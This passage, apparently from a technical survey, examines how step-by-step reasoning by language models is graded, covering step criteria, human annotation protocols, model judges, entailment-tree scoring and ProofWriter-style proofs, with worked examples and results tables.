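Graders also have to decide what a label should record. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the existing criteria into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and describe several kinds of evaluator for each:

| Criterion | A step in the school problem that would fail | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | "The school starts with 16 rulers." | rule-based matching, the writing model's confidence, cross-encoders, model judges |
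| Validity | "Six boxes of 12 make 62 pencils." | rule-based matching, cross-encoders, process reward models, model judges |
| Coherence | "Now add the 12 pencils", before any step has reached 12 | rule-based matching, model judges |
| Utility | "There are 34 more pens than boxes." | rule-based matching, information measures, process reward models, model judges |

Rule-based matching compares the trace with a known solution graph. It can work for problems such as simple arithmetic, but rarely for less structured reasoning. A cross-encoder is a neural network that reads two texts together, typically to decide whether one entails the other. A process reward model is a language model with an extra output layer, trained to assign each step a numerical score.

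The information measures ask how much a step helps a model to predict the answer. In one version, researchers train one model to predict the answer from the question and the step, and another to predict it from the question alone:

```
gain = log p(answer | question, step) − log p'(answer | question)
```

If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 2 bits. A false step can score well on this measure if it points towards the right answer.

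The same confusion affects process reward models, which learn from two different kinds of label. Some learn from judgments of whether each step is correct, and others from the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. For the second kind, a program has a model finish the solution several times from each step, and commonly labels the step good if any attempt reaches the right answer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,000 solutions, using two different models to finish them. The two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of steps, so the labels depend partly on which model finishes the solution.

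An evaluator that judges one criterion well may judge another poorly. In the published results that Lee and Hockenmaier compared, evaluators that judged validity well usually judged coherence well too, but their skill at judging groundedness was only weakly related. Process reward models trained on the chance of success were notably worse at judging validity than those trained on correctness.

Simple automatic checks may measure something other than correctness. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) scored traces by how often neighbouring sentences contradict each other, and found no significant correlation with accuracy across 28 combinations of model and dataset. This is unsurprising, since the school trace would pass despite its multiplication error because each sentence is compatible with the next.

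### REVEAL: separating facts from inferences

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, worked out a full protocol for human graders and used it to build a dataset called REVEAL. They took questions from four datasets that require both knowledge and reasoning, and had three language models of the time answer them in steps of one sentence each. Annotators then answered up to four questions about each step:

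1. Is it relevant to the question? (An irrelevant step does not make the chain incorrect.)
2. Does it bring in a fact, draw an inference, or both?
3. If it brings in a fact, does a given Wikipedia paragraph support it fully, support it partly, contradict it or do neither?
4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the earlier steps?

Annotators checked facts and inferences in separate tasks, since each kind of checking can interfere with the other. When judging inferences, they assumed that all outside facts were true. In one example, the question is whether California or Texas has more people. The model lists populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, then concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the figures.

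Thirteen annotators took part, and each step received five labels per task. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Jacovi and colleagues therefore moved a chain to a separate set, REVEAL-Open, if it had a step on which no three of the five annotators chose the same label. This set contains 224 chains, about 18% of the total. The main set has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, answering 704 questions.

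The reasons annotators disagreed closely match the ambiguities already described. On factual steps, they most often disagreed about how much general knowledge they could add to the Wikipedia paragraph. On inferences, the most common source of disagreement was calculations and units (42% of the disputed steps), followed by unclear references (31%) and an invalid inference earlier in the chain (29%). The protocol does not define correctness for an inference that follows an invalid one.

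In the main set, only 200 of the 1,002 chains were correct throughout. Facts were the main problem, with 77% of chains containing a step that the evidence did not fully support and 18.5% containing a faulty inference. But the 77% figure overstates how often the models were wrong, because 21 of the 40 "unsupported" steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined were true. The search had returned an irrelevant paragraph, for example, or the paragraph supported the claim only for a reader who knew what "ACM" stands for. A groundedness score of this kind therefore partly measures how well the search engine finds evidence.

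The study also tested automatic graders. A cross-encoder with 11 billion parameters was best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step, with an F1 of 88.4 averaged over the labels. It scored only 47.3 on inferences, while the best prompted model, Google's PaLM 2, scored 77.6. The prompted models too often labeled incorrect inferences as correct. All four did better on whole chains when they judged each step and a program combined the verdicts than when they gave one verdict on the chain. GPT-3 rose from 35.6 to 71.9. These models are now old, and the test left out the chains on which people disagreed, so the scores are mainly of historical interest and the gain from judging one step at a time is the more important result.

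### Steps built on a mistake

In the school trace, "12 pencils remain" is false, but it follows from the claim that there were 62. Graders have three main ways to treat such a step. They can label only the first error and ignore later steps. They can count a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. Or they can accept a step that correctly uses a wrong result, as some school examiners do.

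Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, chose the second, strict rule because a competition gives full marks only to a proof that is right throughout. They collected 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions, most of them proofs. After removing unsuitable ones, such as those with a few very dense steps, they kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Expert annotators judged 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong. Under their guidelines, if a solution states 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. The 780 wrong steps therefore include steps that inherited an error, so the count doesn't show how often the models made a new mistake.

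The three rules give the school trace very different scores:

| Step | First error only | Strict | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 rulers left | right | right | right |
| 62 pencils | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 12 pencils remain | no label | wrong | right |
| 25 pens left | no label | right | right |
| 51 items | no label | wrong | right |
| Score | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The first column shows the share of steps before the first error, a measure that appears in a grading prompt in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (2025). The other two columns show step validity rates.

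Zheng and colleagues labelled only the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes those steps from its data for the same reason. But this rule also discards correct steps unrelated to the error, such as the sentence about pens.

Carrying errors forward fits the definition of validity used here, which requires only that a step follow from its premises. REVEAL carries false facts forward but not faulty inferences. The strict rule combines validity with truth, which helps readers who want to know which statements in a proof they can rely on.

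Graders don't have to choose if they record the links between steps. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step that is wrong in itself a "native error" and a sound step with a faulty premise an "accumulation error". Once a grader has marked "62 pencils" as a native error and listed each step's premises, a program can fill in all three columns of the table. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction by labelling premises and conclusions separately, with a category for correct conclusions from false premises.

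*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, uses a milder version of the strict rule. A later step that only repeats an earlier error can still pass, but one that uses the error to advance the argument fails. If a model wrongly reports a dog's bark and later picks an answer because of it, the second step counts as a mistake about what is in the recording, not one of logic.

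### Mistakes that the model takes back

Suppose the school trace continued: "Wait, 6 × 12 is 72, so 22 pencils remain and the total is 61." The answer is now right, but a grader who labels only the first error would still mark the second sentence as wrong. For traces like this, Yang and colleagues propose labeling a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach, so the labels can go from wrong back to right.

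One study showed that existing process reward models handle self-corrected reasoning badly. It tested three of them on two sets of solutions with right answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. Math-Shepherd accepted 79% of the first set but only 27% of the second. The best of the three, from the Qwen family, accepted 98% and 88%.

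People find these cases hard as well. Before the main study in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, six annotators independently graded 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. The researchers settled on a rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. The prompt in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* is more lenient, and a slip doesn't count if the model corrects it at once and never uses it.

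For a trace with many false starts, the choice between these rules could affect the score more than the choice of grader. Researchers who report a first-error score should therefore also explain how they handle withdrawn claims.

### How well models find the wrong steps

Human grading at this level is slow. Each Hard2Verify solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. Pandit and colleagues therefore tested whether models could do the work. Since a judge that accepts everything would be right about 58% of the steps, they used a score called balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of right steps that a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects:

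| Model judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 |

Almost all of the weaker judges' errors were false passes, in which they accepted flawed work. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Human annotators rejected the step, but a judge from ByteDance accepted it without mentioning the gap.

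Finding the first error was harder than labelling steps. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on this task and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Gemini's score rose to 62.8 when it labelled every step and a program picked the first one marked wrong, but the same change lowered the ByteDance model's score from 45.2 to 33.6. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on the easier ProcessBench.

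Judges can also be too strict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both faults in a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. It also rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area on the grounds that the solution hadn't made clear which side was the length. Zhou and colleagues could make the model stricter or more lenient by altering its internal activity just before it wrote each verdict. A uniform shift towards strictness caught more errors but also produced more false fails, in which a grader rejects sound work.

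The 2026 results show little progress at the top of this test. Wang and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of defects instead of a verdict on every step, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The last two scores may understate how well the models find errors. If a model reports a mistake only where it first occurs, the strict rule counts a failure for every later step that inherits it. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, since 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong but it flagged only 62.5% of all the wrong steps. However, the new prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 1.4 points, and Wang and colleagues did not try the original prompt on the other two models.

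They got better results by combining judges. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b graded each solution separately, then debated their findings. Together they scored 82.3, at about a sixth of the cost of one Opus 4.6 run. A simple majority vote worked much less well, because the judges rarely marked exactly the same step as wrong. Most of the gain came from pooling the judges' separate findings. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead has a model rewrite each Hard2Verify solution in a more structured form before checking it.

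Stronger judges exist, at least for other material. On the physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed traces and passed 96% of the sound ones without seeing the reference answer. On average, the eight judges in that study named the exact first error in only 26% of flawed traces. The labels partly explain this low figure, since even people often disagreed about where the first error was.

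### What prose shows and what it leaves out

The main attraction of free-text chain-of-thought is that models already write it without being taught a notation, so a grader can study how they work on a problem, including their doubts, detours and corrections. Wang and colleagues studied 1,920 traces that Nvidia's model Nemotron 3 Super wrote for problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. Each trace was about 13,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A jury of four models found an average of 1.0 defects in traces with a right answer and 4.9 in traces with a wrong one. Among failures of self-monitoring, the most common by far was to keep reasoning from a false premise without correcting it. The jury's descriptions are not reliable enough to accept each one without checking, but grading only the final answers could not have suggested this pattern.

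Much of the best labelled data comes from less natural traces. The models in both Hard2Verify and the physics study had to write in separate steps, and Hard2Verify also asked for a formal, finished proof. These requirements make the solutions easier to grade, but they probably remove many of the false starts that make natural traces hard to grade.

Prose also leaves out which premises a step uses, and a grader who fills them in may give too much credit. The last line of the school trace adds 14, 12 and 25. A reader will assume that the 12 is the number of pencils that remain, but the problem also mentions 12 pencils in a box, and the line would look the same if the model had used that number instead. In the iGSM traces described earlier, a program could catch this kind of mistake because each quantity had its own symbol.

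## Entailment trees: everyday inference with an explicit structure

Each step in an entailment tree names the sentences it uses, so the tree includes the links that prose leaves out. Most published scores for such trees come from EntailmentBank. Dalvi and colleagues scored a model's tree by comparing it with the reference tree, but this turned out to reject many valid trees. The alternative is to judge each step on its own, which requires deciding how strict the judge should be.

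### How annotators built the trees

The questions in EntailmentBank come from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The root of each tree is a statement that combines a question with its right answer. For example, "Which phase of the Moon occurs after a waxing gibbous?" and "full moon" become "a full moon is the moon phase that occurs after a waxing gibbous".

Three student annotators built the trees, usually from the leaves upwards, in a project that took about 600 paid hours. For each question, a search program retrieved a list of possibly relevant facts from WorldTree, a corpus of science and general knowledge written as single sentences. The annotators could add any fact they needed that was not on the list. A different annotator then reviewed each step.

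The annotators followed five rules. Each step had to be an entailment in the everyday sense and make only one inference, such as applying one rule or joining two facts. The tree had to build complex conclusions from simpler ones, end in the hypothesis, and include all the knowledge that a young child would need to answer the question. This last rule explains leaves such as "a full moon is a kind of phase of the moon", which most adults would omit.

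The average tree has 7.6 nodes (leaves, intermediate conclusions and root) and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the largest have 17. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a rule stated in one of the sentences. One such step takes the rule that species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor and applies it to horses and rhinoceroses. Other steps substitute one term for another. For example, light reflects off reflective objects and a mirror is a reflective object, so light reflects off a mirror.

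### Three tasks

Dalvi and colleagues trained EntailmentWriter, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to write a whole tree as one line of text. They adapted the method from ProofWriter, an earlier system for proofs from rules stated in English. The line uses the "sent", "int" and "hypot" labels already shown for Rex. It starts with the leaves and ends with the root, and the model writes each new sentence right after its "int" label first appears.

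They set three tasks, which differ only in the sentences that the model receives along with the question, the answer and the hypothesis:

- **No distractors:** the model gets exactly the leaves of the reference tree and has to join them.
- **Distractors:** it also gets 15 to 20 sentences that it doesn't need. For the question about the Moon, these include "the moon orbits the earth" and "usually means most of the time".
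- **Full corpus:** it has to find the leaves in the whole of WorldTree, together with the facts that the annotators added.

The scoring treats the reference tree as the only valid one. Dalvi and colleagues therefore removed the sentences most similar to the needed ones from the full corpus for each question, so that a model couldn't build an equally good tree from near-duplicates.

### Matching a tree to its reference

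A program first pairs each intermediate conclusion in the model's tree with the reference-tree node whose set of leaves overlaps most with its own. It ignores the conclusions' wording at this stage. To measure overlap, it divides the number of leaves the two nodes share by the number that lie under at least one of them. This ratio is called the Jaccard similarity.

The second tree for Rex, which first concluded that beagles are mammals, shows how this works. That conclusion rests on sent2 and sent3. Its similarity is 1/3 with the reference's "Rex is a dog", 2/3 with "Rex is a mammal" and 1/2 with the hypothesis, so the program pairs it with "Rex is a mammal". It then scores four things:

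| Part of the tree | What has to match the reference |
|---|---|
| Leaves | which of the given sentences the tree uses |
| Steps | which sentences go into each step |
| Intermediates | roughly, the meaning of each new sentence |
| Whole tree | all of the above, without any error |

The leaves, steps and intermediates each get an F1 score and a pass or fail. The step about beagles fails because its inputs are sent2 and sent3, while in the reference "Rex is a mammal" follows from int1 and sent3. The whole tree fails if there is a single failure of this kind.

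To check the intermediates, the program uses BLEURT, a trained measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning, and accepts any score above 0.28. On 300 pairs that people had scored by hand, BLEURT had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, so it would accept about one wrong sentence in five.

In results now mainly of historical interest, EntailmentWriter produced a perfect tree for 35.3% of the test questions without distractors, 25.6% with distractors and 2.9% with the full corpus. In the distractor task, it got 79% of the one-step trees right, 18% of the two-step trees, and only 3 of the 169 longer ones. Of its 87 perfect trees in that task, 69 had a single step and no intermediate conclusion. The full-corpus result depends heavily on the search program, which fetched 25 sentences per question and found, on average, only 66% of the ones needed.

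### Valid trees that score zero

The comparison breaks down when a model joins the right sentences in a different order or in smaller steps. Dalvi and colleagues describe a reference tree that joins three sentences in one step, while the model joins two of them first and then adds the third. The question about the Moon is a case of this kind. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, show the tree that their own system built for it:

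```
sent12: a waxing gibbous is a kind of phase of the moon
sent15: a full moon occurs after a waxing gibbous moon
sent20: a full moon is a kind of phase of the moon

Reference
sent12 & sent15 & sent20 -> hypot

METGEN
sent12 & sent20 -> int1: a full moon and a waxing gibbous moon
                         are kinds of phases of the moon
int1 & sent15   -> hypot
```

Both trees use the same three leaves, so METGEN's tree scores 100% on leaves. Neither of its steps has the same inputs as the reference's only step, so it scores 0% on steps and is marked incorrect overall. Yet its reasoning is no worse than the reference's, and it arguably follows the one-inference-per-step rule more closely.

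Such cases are common. Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 trees that had failed and found that about a quarter were valid. About half had wrong or missing leaves, and a fifth joined the right leaves in invalid steps. In a separate random sample of 50 trees from the task without distractors, human raters accepted 58%, whereas the program had accepted about 36% of all trees in that task. The margin of error for the raters' figure is about 14 percentage points either way, but even the low end, 44%, is above the program's figure.

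The reference can also be wrong. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) found that only 52.3% of the human-written derivations they examined in another dataset passed all their logical checks.

Pairing nodes can also give too much credit. Hong and colleagues describe a tree whose first step combines a needed fact with a distractor and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. The scoring program paired both of the tree's conclusions with the reference's root, so the tree scored 0% on steps but 100% on intermediates. This can happen because the program can pair several nodes with the same reference node without penalty, and because it counts the root as an intermediate conclusion even though the model was given it. Hong and colleagues also fixed an error in the official scoring code that had inflated one of the scores for intermediates, so published figures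 for that score are not all comparable.

### Building a tree one step at a time

EntailmentWriter generated each tree in one go. In a sample of steps from its imperfect trees, Dalvi and colleagues judged only 30% to be correct. The faulty steps often repeated a premise as the conclusion or used a fact that wasn't among the cited premises. Later systems therefore built the tree step by step.

METGEN uses separate modules for three kinds of inference: substituting one thing for another, joining two facts, and applying an if-then rule. Each kind has a forward version, which draws a conclusion from two premises, and a backward version, which takes a conclusion and one premise and proposes the other premise. Another model ranks the next steps and keeps the most promising partial trees. When three students checked 100 steps from the distractor task, they accepted 70% of METGEN's steps and 38% of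 EntailmentWriter's. EntailmentWriter relied on an uncited fact in 17% of its steps, compared with 2% for METGEN.

The automatic score barely registered this improvement. METGEN's steps always have two premises, but 26% of the reference trees in the test set contain a step with three or more, so METGEN automatically fails on all of those. Hong and colleagues had people rate the trees for 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of trees accepted by the program and by people for systems of similar size:

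| System | No distractors: program | No distractors: people | Distractors: program | Distractors: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 35 | 46 | 21 | 26 |
| EntailmentWriter, one step at a time | 35 | 47 | 25 | 35 |
| METGEN | 36 | 53 | 27 | 39 |

Without distractors, METGEN led the original EntailmentWriter by one point when the program scored the trees and by seven when people judged them. A gap of seven points on 100 questions could partly be chance. Still, the program rejects a large share of valid trees, and more of them for some systems than for others, so its score is a poor way to rank systems that are close together.

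With the full corpus, finding the facts is the harder problem. For example, the tree for the hypothesis that an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack to breathe requires the fact that a human is a kind of animal. A search for sentences similar to the hypothesis is unlikely to find that fact. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, therefore ran a new search before each step, using the step the model had just written as part of the query. Their system built perfect trees for 11.5% of the questions, compared with 2.9% for EntailmentWriter, although its model was less than a tenth of the size. When they searched only once, the figure fell to 8.2%.

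*SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) raised the scores a little further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out steps and receives rewards. A step that matched the reference earned 1 point, a step that the finished tree didn't use lost half a point, and any other step lost 1 point. The training therefore has the same weakness as the metric, since it penalizes a valid step that the annotators didn't choose as much as a false one.

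| System | No distractors | Distractors | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, 11 billion parameters (2021) | 35.3% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| METGEN (2022) | 37.0% | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| Iterative retrieval and generation (2022) | 32.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| SEER (2024) | 40.6% | 34.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4, best of three prompting methods (2024) | not reported | not reported | 11.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 was far more capable than the other models in the table, yet it scored slightly below a small model trained on EntailmentBank's own trees. Chen and colleagues attribute its weak structured reasoning partly to invented content. Unfamiliarity with the annotators' habits is another likely reason, because a model trained on over a thousand reference trees can learn how finely to divide a step. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 correctly answered 94% of grade-school word problems from GSM8K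 but matched the reference graph of steps on only 10%. Most of those right answers are unlikely to have come from bad reasoning, so this result also suggests that unfamiliarity lowered GPT-4's score.

### Scoring steps without a reference tree

A reference tree can't be used to score a model that supplies its own facts. Dalvi and colleagues trained one version of EntailmentWriter to write every sentence in the tree, including the leaves, so they had to rate a sample of the results by hand. About 35% of the trees were valid and added information beyond the question and answer.

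Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, had the model do this kind of rating itself. Their system, Entailer, turns each possible answer to a question into a statement and tries to prove it. The model writes a set of premises for the statement and then makes two kinds of judgement, each with a score between 0 and 1. The belief score is how confident it is that a premise is true. The entailment score is how confident it is that the premises together support the conclusion, regardless of whether they are true. Multiplying the scores gives the strength of the proof:

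```
proof score = belief(premise 1) × ... × belief(premise n) × entailment
node score  = the higher of: the model's direct belief in the statement
                             the proof score
```

Suppose Entailer gives the statement "a suit of armour conducts electricity" a belief score of 0.60. It then writes the premises "a suit of armour is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity". If their belief scores are 0.98 and 0.97 and the entailment scores 0.95, the proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.90. This is higher than 0.60, so Entailer keeps the step. It then tries to prove each premise in the same way, replacing the premise's belief score in the product with its node score, and stops where a proof no longer raises the score. Entailer chooses the answer with the strongest proof.

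The belief score approximates what this report calls groundedness, and the entailment score approximates validity. Because the two are separate, a low score shows whether the problem is a fact or an inference. To teach the model the difference, Tafjord and colleagues collected crowdsourced labels for several thousand proofs of wrong answers, such as a proof that rabbits have six legs because rabbits are animals and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the premise that animals have six legs is false.

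Entailer answered 75.2% of the questions in one science dataset correctly, the same share as when the model judged answers directly, without a proof. But its proofs were better explanations than those from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. When raters compared 100 of Entailer's one-step proofs with Macaw's explanations, they judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's and 34% of Macaw's. All of these proofs supported right answers, so the comparison doesn't show how convincing Entailer is when it is wrong.

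The failures show what the two scores miss. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions on which the proof led to a wrong answer although the model's direct judgement was right:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Scarce water forces desert plants to grow closer together. |
| Faulty or ambiguous question | 20% | It is unclear whether "animal" includes humans. |
| Premise that nearly repeats the conclusion | 20% | |
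| Plainly invalid step | 10% | Old leaves fall in autumn and new leaves begin to grow, so new leaves begin to grow in autumn. |
| Possible cause treated as the only one | 9% | Cooking requires heat and fire can heat things, so cooking requires a fire. |
| Exception to a general rule | 8% | Seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often inside a strawberry. |

The near-repetitions follow from the scoring method. If a premise restates the conclusion, the entailment score will be close to 1, so the proof is about as strong as the model's belief in the conclusion itself. False beliefs pass this scoring because the same model writes and judges the premises. To find out whether the premises are true, a scorer has to check them against an outside source.

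Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's proofs faithful because the system always gives the answer with the strongest proof. But the proof doesn't show how the model arrived at the belief scores.

Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, also use no reference tree. They count a hypothesis as proved once the system generates a conclusion that entails it, as judged by a separate entailment model whose score must pass a threshold. This accepts any route to the hypothesis, including METGEN's route to the full moon, but the result depends on the threshold.

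### Better criteria for a step

Tafjord and colleagues acknowledged that "what a person would typically infer" is an imprecise standard and that it had made their training labels noisy. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, tried to replace it with something more exact. They took three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument, and added a fourth. Each gets a score from 1 to 5:

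- **Relevance:** whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the conclusion.
- **Acceptability:** whether a premise is true, or whether the audience would accept it.
- **Redundancy:** whether a premise adds anything once the others are there.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion.

More than 30 written conditions link the scores. For instance, if a premise scores 3 or less on relevance, redundancy or factual truth, the step can score at most 4 for sufficiency. In one example, the conclusion is that erosion best explains why the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises are that changes in the canyon's landscape include widening, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't show that erosion widened the canyon, and the last one adds little. The step scores 2 for sufficiency.

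Four of the researchers used these rules to label about 1,000 steps that OpenAI models had proposed. Before they discussed their differences, their labels agreed 79% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53. The labels collected for Entailer had 70% agreement and an alpha of 0.34. The rules may not explain all of this gain, since the four annotators had written them together and were labelling different material. An alpha of 0.53 is still only moderate, about the same as in REVEAL.

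True premises should never be sufficient for a false conclusion, so steps towards wrong answers offer a check on the labels. On science questions the labels passed this check, as the annotators rated none of those steps as sufficient. On questions about films, places and other details from Wikipedia, where the annotators didn't rate factual truth, they rated some steps towards wrong answers as sufficient.

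Weir and colleagues then gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and used it to score whole trees. They applied a weakest-link rule, which gives each tree the score of its lowest-scoring step. Entailer multiplies the step scores instead, and the two methods can rank trees differently. A tree with four steps that each score 0.9 gets 0.9 by the weakest-link rule and 0.66 by multiplication, while a single-step tree scored 0.8 gets 0.8 by both. Multiplication can estimate how likely the entire tree is to hold, if errors in different steps are independent. The weakest-link rule is useful for finding a serious flaw, and it doesn't penalise a model for writing out small steps.

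### Little use as a benchmark today

Entailment trees now appear to be rarely used as a benchmark. The perfect-tree scores in *SEER* date from 2024, and comparable scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs*, Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B three worked examples and compared their trees with the references. With the best method, GPT-4's F1 score for steps was only 0.18 on EntailmentBank, compared with 0.83 on PrOntoQA. PrOntoQA's generated problems leave much less choice about how to reach the conclusion. But GPT-4's F1 score for choosing the right sentences in EntailmentBank was also only 0.36, so differences in how it joined them explain only part of its low score for steps.

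Researchers still use the data and the notation for other purposes. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) splits the trees into single steps and uses each step as an example of premises with a conclusion. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) has a model build a tree to reach its answer. Neither paper aims to match a whole reference tree.

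No recent result shows that current models have mastered the task, but the low scores from 2024 are no guide to what they can do. A higher score would be hard to interpret, because once models reason well, a growing share of the remaining mismatches will probably be valid trees that the annotators didn't think of.

### How strict an everyday inference must be

The format remains useful for diagnosis because a tree shows which facts a model put forward and how it joined them. One EntailmentBank question asks why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide (to find food). A grader can see that EntailmentWriter's tree is missing a leaf, the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, and so doesn't show that animals are food for them.

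The tree alone can't show whether a given step is good enough. One example in EntailmentBank starts from the premises that a compound is made of two or more elements chemically combined and that sodium chloride is made of two elements chemically combined. It concludes that sodium chloride is a compound. The step is valid if the first premise is a definition, but if that premise only describes compounds, the step has the same form as "all dogs have four legs, this table has four legs, so this table is a dog". Most readers will take the first premise as a definition because they already know that sodium chloride is a compound.

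Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this way of deciding "entailment by democracy". They argue that asking ordinary readers is reasonable for studying how people use language, but provides no standard for correct inference. People make systematic reasoning errors, and a model could score well by copying those errors. Some researchers wanted a lay standard from the start. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote the linguist Christopher Manning, who proposed in 2006 that judges be careful and reasonably well informed, but not specialists in meaning.

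A stricter rule for accepting steps can change the results a lot. Annotators for the earlier collections were asked little more than whether the reasoning went wrong, and they accepted most steps. Under the rules of Weir and colleagues, only 27% of steps scored 4 or 5 for sufficiency, the level they counted as entailment. The steps came from different models and questions, so the rules don't account for the whole difference. Even a score of 4 allows minor gaps that wouldn't trouble an ordinary reader, and Weir and colleagues hold that the right level depends on the subject. A share of valid steps is therefore hard to interpret unless the scorer also publishes the rule for accepting a step.

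## Proof trees: derivations that a program can check

With proof trees, the scorer lists the permitted rules before any model writes a step. A program then applies that list in the same way to every model, so whether a step is valid doesn't depend on a typical reader's judgement. This works only for problems that are regular or formal enough for the program to read.

### Small worlds described in English

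Early datasets of this kind used very regular English. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses small invented worlds that a program generates in logic and then puts into English with fixed sentence patterns. In one of these worlds, Charlie is blue and big, anyone blue is kind, kind people are young, and anyone both big and young is quiet. The question is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue, so he is kind and therefore young, and since he is also big, he is quiet.

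If the given information neither proves nor disproves that Charlie is green, the right answer depends on a convention. Under the closed-world assumption, any claim without a proof is false, so the answer is "false"; under the open-world assumption, it is "unknown". Tafjord and colleagues made a version of the data for each assumption.

Their system, also called ProofWriter, gives its proofs as a line of labels. For Charlie the line is:

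```
# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16
```

Charlie is blue (fact 16), so by rule 11 he is kind (conclusion 3), and so by rule 12 he is young (conclusion 2). Because he is young and also big (fact 5), he is quiet by rule 18 (conclusion 1). The worlds are so small that a program can list every proof of a claim, although some claims have more than 3,000. A model's proof counts as right if it exactly matches any proof on the list. This avoids the main fault of the EntailmentBank score, which compares a proof only with the annotators' tree.

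Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of writing a proof. In the all-at-once method, the model writes the answer and the whole proof in one go. In the iterative method, it writes a single new conclusion that follows from one rule, a program adds this conclusion to the facts, and the model runs again on the enlarged world. When the model finds nothing more to add, the program looks for the question among the conclusions and assembles the proof from the recorded steps. Both models learned from problems with proofs up to three rules deep, then faced deeper ones. The table gives the share of right answers and right proofs in the closed-world version:

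| Depth of proof | All at once: answers | All at once: proofs | Iterative: answers | Iterative: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.7% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 27.4% | 98.9% | 87.8% |

The all-at-once model was slightly better at proof depths seen in training and much worse at greater depths. The iterative model handles a deeper proof as a longer series of one-step problems, and it rarely got a step wrong. But the iterative method is wasteful because it derives every conclusion it can before using the question, and each new conclusion takes up some of the model's limited input.

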